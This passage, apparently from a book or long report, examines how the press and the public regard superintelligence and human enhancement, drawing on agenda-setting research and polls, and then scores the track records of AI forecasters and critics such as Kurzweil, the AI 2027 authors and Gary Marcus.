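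## What do the media and the public make of these visions?

Politicians who vote on AI laws have to think about voters, who hear about superintelligence from journalists, films and AI companies. Promoters may have drawn voters' attention to superintelligence and human enhancement without making them want either. To test this, researchers have to measure attention and approval separately.

### Measuring attention

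The standard way to measure agenda-setting comes from a study of the 1968 American presidential campaign, which McCombs and Shaw published in 1972 as *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, "What are you most concerned about these days?" and which two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how much attention each issue got in the newspapers, magazines and television news that these voters relied on.

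The correlation between the most prominent coverage and the voters' answers was 0.967, where 1 would mean that voters' concerns rose exactly in line with the coverage and 0 that the two were unrelated.

Researchers can also compare rankings alone. Suppose the news gives most space to foreign policy, followed by crime, taxes, welfare and civil rights. Voters put crime first and foreign policy second but otherwise agree. The rank correlation is

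1 − 6Σd² ÷ n(n² − 1)

where n is the number of issues and d is the difference between an issue's two ranks. Two of the five issues are one place out, so the answer is 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (5 × 24), or 0.9.

Among voters who leaned towards a candidate, concerns matched the news as a whole better than the news about their own candidate in 18 of 24 comparisons. People can evidently pick up a topic from coverage of a politician they don't support. Promoters of superintelligence may have had roughly the same effect on people who don't support them.

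McCombs and Shaw knew they had not proved that the news caused the voters' concerns. Editors might have printed what readers already cared about, or editors and voters might have reacted to the same events, such as the war in Vietnam. They thought both explanations unlikely because journalists and readers usually disagree about what is interesting, and few voters could follow a national campaign except through the news.

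Many people can now form an opinion of AI from their own experience rather than from the news. About a quarter of American adults use chatbots every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). But nobody has used a superintelligence, so people still depend on others for their idea of what one would be like.

An experiment can show whether the news is the cause. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 American news outlets, most of them small, to run stories on an agreed subject at randomly chosen times. They reported in 2017 that Americans wrote almost 20 per cent more social media posts about the subject on the first day. A similar experiment could show whether stories about superintelligence make people think about it more. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment with headlines about extinction instead tested what readers concluded about AI.

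### Whom journalists quote

If the news influences what people think about, promoters have good reason to seek coverage. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of reporting on AI in six British news outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about companies' products, announcements and other initiatives, and 12 per cent mentioned Elon Musk, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities.

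Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, also looked at how the tone of articles related to the people journalists cited. They studied 208 articles on AI published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students recorded whether each article stressed benefits or costs, and whether the people it cited had a stake in the AI product discussed. University researchers who had developed the product counted as having a stake.

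| People cited | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The differences are large, but the interviews may not have caused them. An article's subject could determine both its sources and its tone. A journalist writing about a new product will naturally ring the company that makes it, while one writing about police surveillance is more likely to ring a civil liberties lawyer. The *Journal* also stressed benefits in a larger share of its articles (58 per cent) than the *Post* did (29 per cent).

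The students also found fewer grandiose promises about AI than complaints that it had fallen short of earlier ones. Nine in ten articles were mainly about the present. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" rarely appeared, and when they did, someone was usually criticising them.

By then, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been out for seven years, and OpenAI had been working towards AGI for about six. Promoters had won over investors and some researchers long before these newspapers wrote much about their main idea. Coverage of AI rose sharply in 2023, after people had tried ChatGPT.

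Even then, much of the reporting was about the present. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis, sorted 300 articles from the same three newspapers into eight themes, including misinformation, work, environmental harm and whether the AI boom was a bubble. But the company leaders Musk and Sam Altman appeared frequently in *The New York Times*' coverage of AI from January to March 2024, according to a New Protagonist Network study described in Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*.

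### A gloomier press in North America

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 8,924 English-language articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. They used two language models to state the moral of each article. The moral of a story about a biased hiring program, for example, might be that companies should test software before trusting it. Piper and Pearman then sorted the morals into groups, such as calls for caution and celebrations of innovation.

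North American articles were more likely to carry a cautionary moral than articles from the other regions, by 15 percentage points. One might conclude that North American journalists are especially worried about AI. Piper and Pearman checked by adding 4,000 articles on other subjects, and found that North American news was gloomier in general:

| Negative articles | About AI | About other subjects |
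|---|---|---|
| North America | 33% | 41% |
| Other regions | 13–15% | 15–25% |

Adjusting for the articles' tone reduced the gap in cautionary morals from 15 points to 5. This may overcorrect, since some articles are negative because an AI system has done harm. Still, the North American press covers AI more favorably than other subjects.

The comparison reveals little about what most people in China read, since mainland China's English-language papers are state-run and written largely for foreigners. Newspapers in other languages can be critical too. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study that found reporting in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from 2020 to 2023 to be more critical than scholars had assumed.

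The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) counted 293,729 articles about generative AI in mainstream European online media between January 2022 and July 2025, or about 225 a day.

In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, the critic Nathalie Maréchal (2026) complains that mainstream discussion treats two of the promoters' conclusions as settled fact: that AI is the most transformative technology of all time, and that people can only adapt to it. She may be right that the first is treated this way, since even a cautious article can assume that AI is very powerful. Her claim about the second is harder to reconcile with the many stories that conclude somebody should restrain AI.

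### Founders and audiences share their stories

Both the public and promoters also get their ideas of superintelligence from fiction. I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion in 1965, advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew. Vernor Vinge wrote novels as well as forecasts. When OpenAI announced a new talking version of ChatGPT in May 2024, Altman posted the single word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with his operating system.

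Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, asked why so many leaders of technology companies admire Iain M. Banks, a Scottish socialist who disliked the very rich. Banks's Culture novels describe a civilisation without money, scarcity or compulsory work, run by superintelligent machines called Minds. Musk has called himself a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks", and SpaceX has named the ships on which its rockets land after spaceships in the novels. Jeff Bezos counts Banks among his favourites, Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his book club, and Demis Hassabis considers the series "the best picture of a post-AGI future". (For Altman, Boucher and McAvan cite only commentators who see a resemblance.)

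Boucher and McAvan think these readers miss how ambivalent the books are. Banks himself described humans' position in the Culture as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". The Culture has a secret service, Special Circumstances, which manipulates and sometimes kills people for ends the Minds consider good. In Boucher and McAvan's view, the novels appeal to technology leaders because they seem to justify lost jobs and weaker democracy now for the sake of abundance later.

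Dario Amodei drew a more attractive lesson from Banks in *Machines of Loving Grace*. In *The Player of Games*, a citizen of the Culture defeats a cruel emperor at the game that decides who rules the empire. Amodei took this as a sign that the Culture's tolerant values are "a winning strategy". But Boucher and McAvan note that the Minds had manipulated the hero into playing. Amodei left this out, though it is the part of the plot that should most interest anyone who might have to live under a superintelligence. His use of the book hardly shows that he favors secret manipulation, since he was arguing for fairness and cooperation.

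Boucher and McAvan show what the founders read and praise, but they do not show that this reading changed what the founders did. They accept that fiction did not determine the founders' behaviour, but they overreach when they interpret the name of Musk's family office, Excession, as a sign that he sees himself as a superior intellect beyond ordinary morality, since he may just have liked the novel of that name.

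Science fiction could make superintelligence familiar to everybody without making everybody want it, because audiences often know different stories. Someone who grew up on *The Terminator* and someone who loves Iain M. Banks's novels have both spent hours imagining machines more powerful than people, but only the Banks reader is likely to look forward to them.

### Is AI moving too fast?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults. According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent chose "too fast", including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. The margin of error for the whole sample was 2.9 percentage points.

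Other pollsters offered different answer choices. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) includes people who were not sure. Axios and the Harris Poll gave 2,123 adults only two choices in May 2025, according to AURN's *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly*. Fox News also gave voters two choices.

| Answers on offer | Slower or more careful | About right | Faster | Not sure |
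|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too fast, about right or too slow (AP and NORC) | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |
| Too quickly, about right, too slowly or not sure (Pew) | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Go slowly and "get it right the first time", or go fast and risk mistakes (Axios and Harris) | 77% | – | 23% | – |
| Develop AI carefully, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Fox News) | about 80% | – | about 20% | – |

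When people could answer "not sure", the share who thought AI was moving too fast barely changed, but the other answers lost support. The polls were seven months apart, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that worried people hold firmer opinions than contented ones. Questions with two choices produced larger majorities for caution because they removed the middle answer and hardly anyone likes the idea of getting something wrong. The Fox News question included a reason to hurry, but only a fifth of voters chose that answer.

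People who want AI development to slow down may still want the technology. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll in which about half of Americans said promoting technological innovation should be extremely or very important to the government, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans were using AI more even as their opinion of it worsened.

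Most Americans also have little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly (59 per cent) or in the government to regulate it (67 per cent), according to University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*. In a May 2026 YouGov poll for *The Economist*, 51 per cent of Americans were pessimistic about AI's effects on society and 25 per cent were optimistic, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

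### Should anyone build superintelligence?

Organisations that want to restrain superintelligence paid for some of the best-known polls about it. The AI Policy Institute, an American group that campaigns for stricter rules, commissioned several from YouGov in 2023. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports that in one, 75 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. In another, 63 per cent wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, 16 per cent disagreed and 21 per cent didn't know.

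People can easily agree that something "could someday" happen. When other pollsters asked American adults that year how likely AI was to cause human extinction within ten years, only about 9 per cent thought it at least moderately likely. Someone could sincerely agree with the first statement and still worry much more about everyday concerns such as rent.

In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults, shortly before it called for a ban on developing superintelligence. It reported that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either at all or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation.

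The 64 per cent combines people who reject superintelligence permanently with people who would accept it on one condition. Altman's own proposal for limits on AI includes a similar condition, so he could agree to a version of this one. The poll is therefore good evidence that few Americans support an unregulated race, but it does not show that most would refuse a superintelligence they believed to be safe.

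### Would people want enhancement?

People are much more willing to use technology to treat illness than to improve healthy bodies. In November 2021, Pew asked more than 10,000 American adults about brain chips. Only 13 per cent thought it would be good for society if people widely used them to process information faster and more accurately, and 56 per cent thought it would be bad. But 77 per cent favoured implants that would help paralysed people to move. These answers suggest that Neuralink has a political reason to start with patients, as well as good commercial and medical ones.

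Opinion on gene editing depends just as heavily on the purpose. In 2018, 72 per cent of Americans told Pew that it was appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would otherwise have at birth, but only 19 per cent approved of doing so to make the baby more intelligent. When Pew put similar questions to people in 20 countries and territories in 2019 and 2020, median approval was 70 per cent for treating disease and 14 per cent for raising intelligence. India was an exception, with 64 per cent approving of editing for intelligence.

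In 2013, Pew asked Americans whether they would want treatments that slowed ageing and let people live to at least 120. While 38 per cent said they would and 56 per cent said they would not, 68 per cent thought that most other people would. Some of those who would not may have imagined decades in a nursing home. In a later online survey by Yaël Donner and colleagues, most people wanted to live that long if they were promised physical and mental health. One of her co-authors, Joe Betts-LaCroix, went on to lead Retro Biosciences, the longevity company that Altman funded. He had an interest in the answer, but the promise of health also fairly describes what such companies hope to sell.

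### Attention without approval?

For AI in general, this fits the United States fairly well. Pew found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was still 50 per cent in 2025. News coverage grew a great deal over the same period. As in Chapel Hill, this doesn't prove that the coverage changed people's minds, because ChatGPT may have both attracted journalists and worried the public.

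The promoters were also not solely responsible for the attention. They had talked about superintelligence for decades, but the three American newspapers hardly used the word in the year before ChatGPT. A working product seems to have drawn more attention than the books and conferences. Promoters did raise much of the money for the product, though, and once people were curious about AI, journalists could easily find founders to quote about where it was going.

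It is harder to tell how much attention the public pays to superintelligence itself, because people who have never thought about it can still answer a pollster who asks whether anyone should build it. McCombs and Shaw avoided this problem by letting voters name their own concerns. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and as late as 2024 hardly anyone mentioned AI. The evidence on enhancement is even thinner, because the content analyses are about AI and most of Pew's questions are several years old.

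The pattern is also partly American. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of people in China thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Ipsos polls online, so its Chinese respondents are more urban and educated than the country as a whole, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Piper and Pearman found a similar contrast in news coverage. Positive coverage might make readers more optimistic, or both the coverage and public opinion might reflect something else, such as recent experience of fast economic growth.

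Public approval also depends on what promoters ask for. Altman wants the public to welcome smarter AI, but most Americans so far would prefer it to arrive more slowly. The Future of Life Institute wants companies to stop until they can show that superintelligence is safe, a position much closer to what people tell pollsters. When the heads of the leading AI companies signed a warning about extinction in 2023, they may have helped persuade the public that AI is dangerous without persuading it that their companies should be the ones to build it.

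## How well have promoters and critics predicted?

When someone says that superintelligence is two years away, or that it is a fantasy, listeners can reasonably ask how that person's earlier forecasts turned out. Judging this fairly takes care, because many technology forecasts are too vague to be proved wrong.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast needs a date, and it has to be specific enough that a promoter and a critic would agree on whether it came true. "People will cure ageing" can't be proved wrong because it has no deadline. The forecast also shouldn't be obvious, or a forecaster could build a perfect record by predicting every year that phones will have better cameras. Someone else should judge the results, because forecasters may judge their own predictions too generously.

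When forecasters give probabilities, their accuracy is usually measured by the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50 per cent to everything always scores 0.25, so a forecaster should at least beat that.

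Most promoters and critics hedge their predictions with words such as "could". Altman's 2024 forecast of superintelligence, quoted in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'* (Morris, 2024), begins "It is possible", so he can still defend it if superintelligence has not arrived by 2038.

### Kurzweil's marks

Ray Kurzweil deserves credit for putting dates on his predictions. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the technology of 2009, 2019 and 2029 in detail, and in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) he marked his own forecasts for 2009. The programmer Dan Luu, who has reviewed the records of several futurists, reports that Kurzweil marked 115 of 147 correct and another 12 "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. Together these make up 86 per cent. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that in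 an earlier count he had given himself 102 out of 108, or 94 per cent.

Kurzweil's claim about the accuracy of his forecasts has grown stronger with repetition. He told Fortune in 2017 that 86 per cent of them were correct and 78 per cent were correct "exactly to the year". AI for Good, a United Nations website, reports him as saying that 86 per cent were correct to the year.

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, asked volunteers to rate the same book's forecasts for 2009. He divided the forecasts into 172 statements, which nine people rated on a five-point scale from true to false. A separate group did the same through a volunteering website. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019.

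| Who marked the forecasts | Year forecast | True or weakly true | False or weakly false | Couldn't decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | – | – |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Volunteers from the website | 2009 | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 65% | 10% |

Some of the gap comes from how people divide a prediction into separate statements. Kurzweil predicted that drivers would use intelligent roads for long journeys, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, so Kurzweil gained a point for saying where intelligent roads would mostly be absent. A forecaster can also turn one success into several by separately predicting faster chips in laptops, supercomputers and other devices.

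The volunteers weren't ideal judges either, since some may not have heard of obscure products that would have counted in Kurzweil's favour. For the 2019 forecasts, Armstrong told them to ignore how trivial a statement was. They gave their best mark to the forecast that an underclass would still be an issue. They agreed unanimously on only five statements, all about virtual reality and all false. (One was that telephone calls would routinely project three-dimensional images into people's eyes.)

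Armstrong called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator" and thought that even 30 per cent was far better than chance, though this was only his impression. Nobody knows how a well-informed engineer would have scored on the same list in 1999.

Kurzweil's mistakes follow a pattern. One reader of Armstrong's assessment noticed that Kurzweil had expected too much of biology and of hardware, such as carbon nanotube chips, but had done much better on software. Speech recognition and machine translation arrived, though later than he predicted. His most important forecast, that machines will reach the human level by 2029, is also about software. Its deadline is still three years away, and it looks much less eccentric than it did in 1999.

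### Vinge, Drexler and de Grey

Vernor Vinge knew that AI forecasts tended to be postponed. In his 1993 essay he admitted the writer Charles Platt's point that enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To avoid what he called a "relative-time ambiguity", Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He repeated both dates in Vinge (2010), *The Technological Singularity*.

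Vinge was right that the singularity would not happen before 2005. His main forecast, that it would happen within thirty years, was wrong when the period ended in March 2023, but his outer limit of 2030 is still open. Some people think the singularity has begun. Clark (2026), *Import AI 477*, describes the world as being in its early stages. The text is a speech that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October 2026. Clark is well informed, but he is also judging his own side's success. By late 2026 AI systems did better than people at many intellectual tasks, but not at nearly all of them, so it is too early to judge Vinge's 2030 limit.

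Eric Drexler is harder to score because he avoided dates. In *Engines of Creation* he argued that an engineer can work out what the laws of physics allow without knowing when anyone will build it. The distinction is sensible, but it leaves no date by which his predictions can be judged wrong. Forty years after the book, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. Chemists have taken the first step on his route, designing new proteins, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Drexler also did well on computers, devoting a chapter to linked electronic documents several years before the World Wide Web.

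The longevity campaigner Aubrey de Grey made his best-known forecast in 2004, when he told the BBC that the first person to live to 1,000 might already be 60. Even if he was right, that person would now look like any other 82-year-old, and nobody could confirm the forecast before the thirtieth century. He has also proposed a much better test, which is to take mice that would normally live to three, start treating them at two, and keep them alive until five. He thought scientists could do this within about ten years if they had enough money. They haven't done it, but they never got the money he asked for, so strictly the forecast is void. In 2021 de Grey made a forecast that can be checked, giving even odds that by 2036 medicine would be adding years to people's lives faster than they age.

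### The AI forecasts of 2024 and 2025

Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026, but might take much longer. The date commits him to very little, but his definition of powerful AI is unusually specific, so it can at least show how far AI has come. Three parts of it are fairly easy to check against the end of 2026:

- **It can prove unsolved theorems.** AI systems can do this. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859, came in November 2026 with the help of AI. An analysis on LessWrong, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months. The earlier record for a whole year was four.
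- **It can do anything that a person can do remotely, and do it better than the most capable people.** AI systems can't do this yet. The Remote Labor Index gives them real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best system managed 2.5 per cent. Thirteen months later Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.
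- **It can work alone for hours, days or weeks.** This is partly true. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours. In March the figure was 23 per cent.

Amodei himself doesn't think powerful AI has arrived. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei 2026), published in June, he expected it if AI kept improving with computing power for another year or two. His earliest date was therefore slightly too early, though he was much closer than anyone who dismissed language models as a dead end.

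*AI 2027* is a bolder forecast. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote this scenario partly because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. In it, a fictional company automates its programming early in 2027 and has a superintelligence by the end of that year. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but thought it more likely than not that AGI would come later. (If someone gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and each of the next eight years 10 per cent, 2027 is the likeliest year, but the chance doesn't reach half until 2030.)

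In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed the first nine months of the AI 2027 scenario, which they had helped write. They estimated that AI had progressed at about 65 per cent of the pace they had forecast, and raised this to about 75 per cent in July 2026. They had forecast that the best score on a well-known coding test would reach 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, compared with their forecast of $18 billion.

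The scenario allowed 21 months from April 2025 to automated programming and 33 months to superintelligence. At 65 per cent of that pace, reaching them would take about 32 and 51 months, until December 2027 and the middle of 2029.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts, but they published their data and chose the less flattering of two ways of averaging it. Their forecast of the length of programming tasks AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability still shows why an outsider should do the grading. AI progressed at 1.04 times the pace of the forecast they had meant to publish, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph they did publish, which contained an error. A strict grader would use the published graph, since it was the one readers saw.

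In early 2026 Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would automate programming by 2029, and Lifland's equivalent date was in the early 2030s. Both then began to move their dates earlier. By April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's date was mid-2028.

The largest revision came on 10 November, in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding progress up 1.7 times, which put the company five months ahead of the 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 per cent chance. If METR is right, forecasters known for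 expecting AI early expected it too late this time. Their most aggressive forecast would have a Brier score of at least 0.92 (0.96²), where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

They now all think that, unless companies deliberately slow down, a company will probably have AI in 2027 that it would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. These are proper forecasts, but they depend heavily on METR's estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters also wrote in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

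Forecasters who revise their dates every few months could eventually be right just because they revise so often, so a fair assessment scores every version, not only the last. On the evidence so far, the April 2025 version was somewhat too fast on most measures, and the more cautious versions that followed underestimated the speed of AI research.

### The critics' record

Critics make forecasts too, though they seldom call them that. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known claims about AI, two of them by critics. One was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who compared AI to alchemy in 1965. He was scornful of chess programs, and in 1967 he lost a game to one. But he correctly predicted that the methods of the time would not soon lead to general intelligence, when many leading researchers thought they would.

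The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a persistent critic of hype, has followed most of the rules. On 1 January 2018 he published dated forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and space that run to 2050, and promised to score them every year, starting with Brooks (2019), *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*. In many of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year. For example, he wrote that before 2048 nobody would build a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog. This is the reverse of a promoter's forecast, because it can be proved wrong at any time before 2048 but can't be proved right until then. Brooks could therefore look right for decades even if he turns out to be wrong.

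Predictions that AI progress was about to stall have done badly. Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. ChatGPT came out that November, and the much stronger GPT-4 the following March. Marcus was right, though, that such systems were unreliable. Leading models still often guess when they lack the relevant information.

Marcus has since made a much better forecast, with a date, specific tasks and a panel of judges, which is more than most people on either side have offered. At the end of 2024 he and Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027, including writing books good enough for a Pulitzer prize. The loser will give money to charity, $2,000 if it is Marcus and $20,000 if it is Brundage. At those odds, Brundage needs a 91 per cent chance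 of winning to break even on average (20 ÷ 22).

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academic researchers. It found that 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The prediction had no deadline, and "current approaches" can be read broadly. Companies have since combined larger models with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which already existed in 2025. If that produced AGI, either side could claim to have been right. The majority hasn't been proved wrong, but its doubts look weaker than they did.

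Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most careful case against imminent upheaval in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that people will take decades to reorganise their work around AI, as they did with electricity, however quickly the inventions come. This has held up fairly well. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American output per hour rose 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, an ordinary rate.

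Narayanan and Kapoor also named two things that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people: forecasting political events, and persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions are now in doubt. In a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus over the summer of 2026, ten professionals beat the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points a year earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues found in June 2026 that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate money. Giving to charity isn't necessarily against the donor's interests, so this result weakens the prediction about persuasion but doesn't clearly refute it.

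Cole Donovan, a former White House science official and a supporter of fusion energy, compared superintelligence to fusion in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* (Donovan, 2025), writing that promoters of both always seem to be one round of investment away from utopia. The literal forecast in his title was correct. But his dismissal of language models as "bad at math" was already out of date, because two companies' models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The comparison with fusion also looks weak now, because no fusion company sells electricity, while AI companies sell tens of billions of dollars' worth of working products.

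Donovan's claim that nobody knows how to measure a superintelligence was better supported. Companies were still arguing about how to do it a year later. He also warned that governments might neglect clean energy and education while they waited for AI to solve everything. That neglect would be harmful even if superintelligence arrived when predicted.

### From theorems to cures

Success in mathematics is good evidence that AI can do difficult intellectual work. It is weaker evidence for the benefits Amodei promised, because a computer can check a proof in hours, while a cancer drug needs years of human trials, as Amodei acknowledged.

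Amodei's medical forecasts also rest on trends that don't fully support them. He thought that 50 to 100 years of compressed progress might cut cancer death rates by 95 per cent or more, because they have been falling by about 2 per cent a year. But at that rate they would fall by 64 per cent in 50 years and 87 per cent in 100, and a 95 per cent fall would take 148 years. He based his forecast of a 150-year lifespan on the near-doubling of life expectancy in the twentieth century. As he admits, that increase came largely from fewer children dying, and medicine can't repeat that gain.

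AI Progress Tracker's *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker* (2026), an independent website, scores 18 promises from Amodei's essay from 0 to 100. On 30 November 2026 the average score was 18, with 10 for longer lives and 5 for economic growth in poor countries. The scores are rough because an AI model assigns them from the week's news. They also don't show that Amodei was wrong, because his five-to-ten-year timeline starts only when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives in 2027, the cures he predicts would be due between 2032 and 2037.

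Anyone can now check some promises about AGI, such as how well AI performs on freelance projects or whether a programming score reached 85 per cent in a given month. Belsunces Gonçalves's claim that such promises are nearly impossible to verify in the present still holds for the ones most people would care about, such as cures and abundance, and for any forecast of superintelligence that doesn't define it.

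Human enhancement has moved much more slowly than AI. In the thirteen months when the best AI score on freelance work rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent, Neuralink gave implants to only about twenty more people. Software developers can test a change the same day, while longevity researchers may wait years to learn whether a treatment worked. That difference probably also explains why Kurzweil's predictions were more accurate for software than for biology. AI may speed up laboratory work, but researchers still have to wait for people to age to learn whether a treatment extends their lives.

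### The forecasters nobody remembers

Famous forecasters are a misleading sample. Suppose 1,000 people each make ten forecasts by tossing a coin. About eleven will get at least nine right (1,000 × 11 ÷ 1,024). Journalists will interview those eleven and forget the rest, and the public may conclude that some people can predict the future.

People also cite one person's forecasts selectively. Kurzweil's admirers often mention his prediction that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 2000, which happened in 1997, but they rarely mention his failed prediction of three-dimensional telephone calls. Critics can mislead in the opposite direction by collecting only the promises that failed.

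Choosing forecasts before knowing how they turned out avoids selection bias. Armstrong began his own check of Kurzweil's forecasts by picking ten at random, and found five more or less true, four more or less false and one that he couldn't classify. Surveys and forecasting contests also help, because wrong answers stay in the record.

Daniel Kokotajlo's record needs the same care. In August 2021 he wrote a scenario that correctly predicted limits on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason step by step. Its accuracy is one reason people paid attention to *AI 2027*, but forecasts that turn out right are more likely to become well known, even when they were lucky. The forecasts he has published since then are a fairer test because people were already following his work when he made them.
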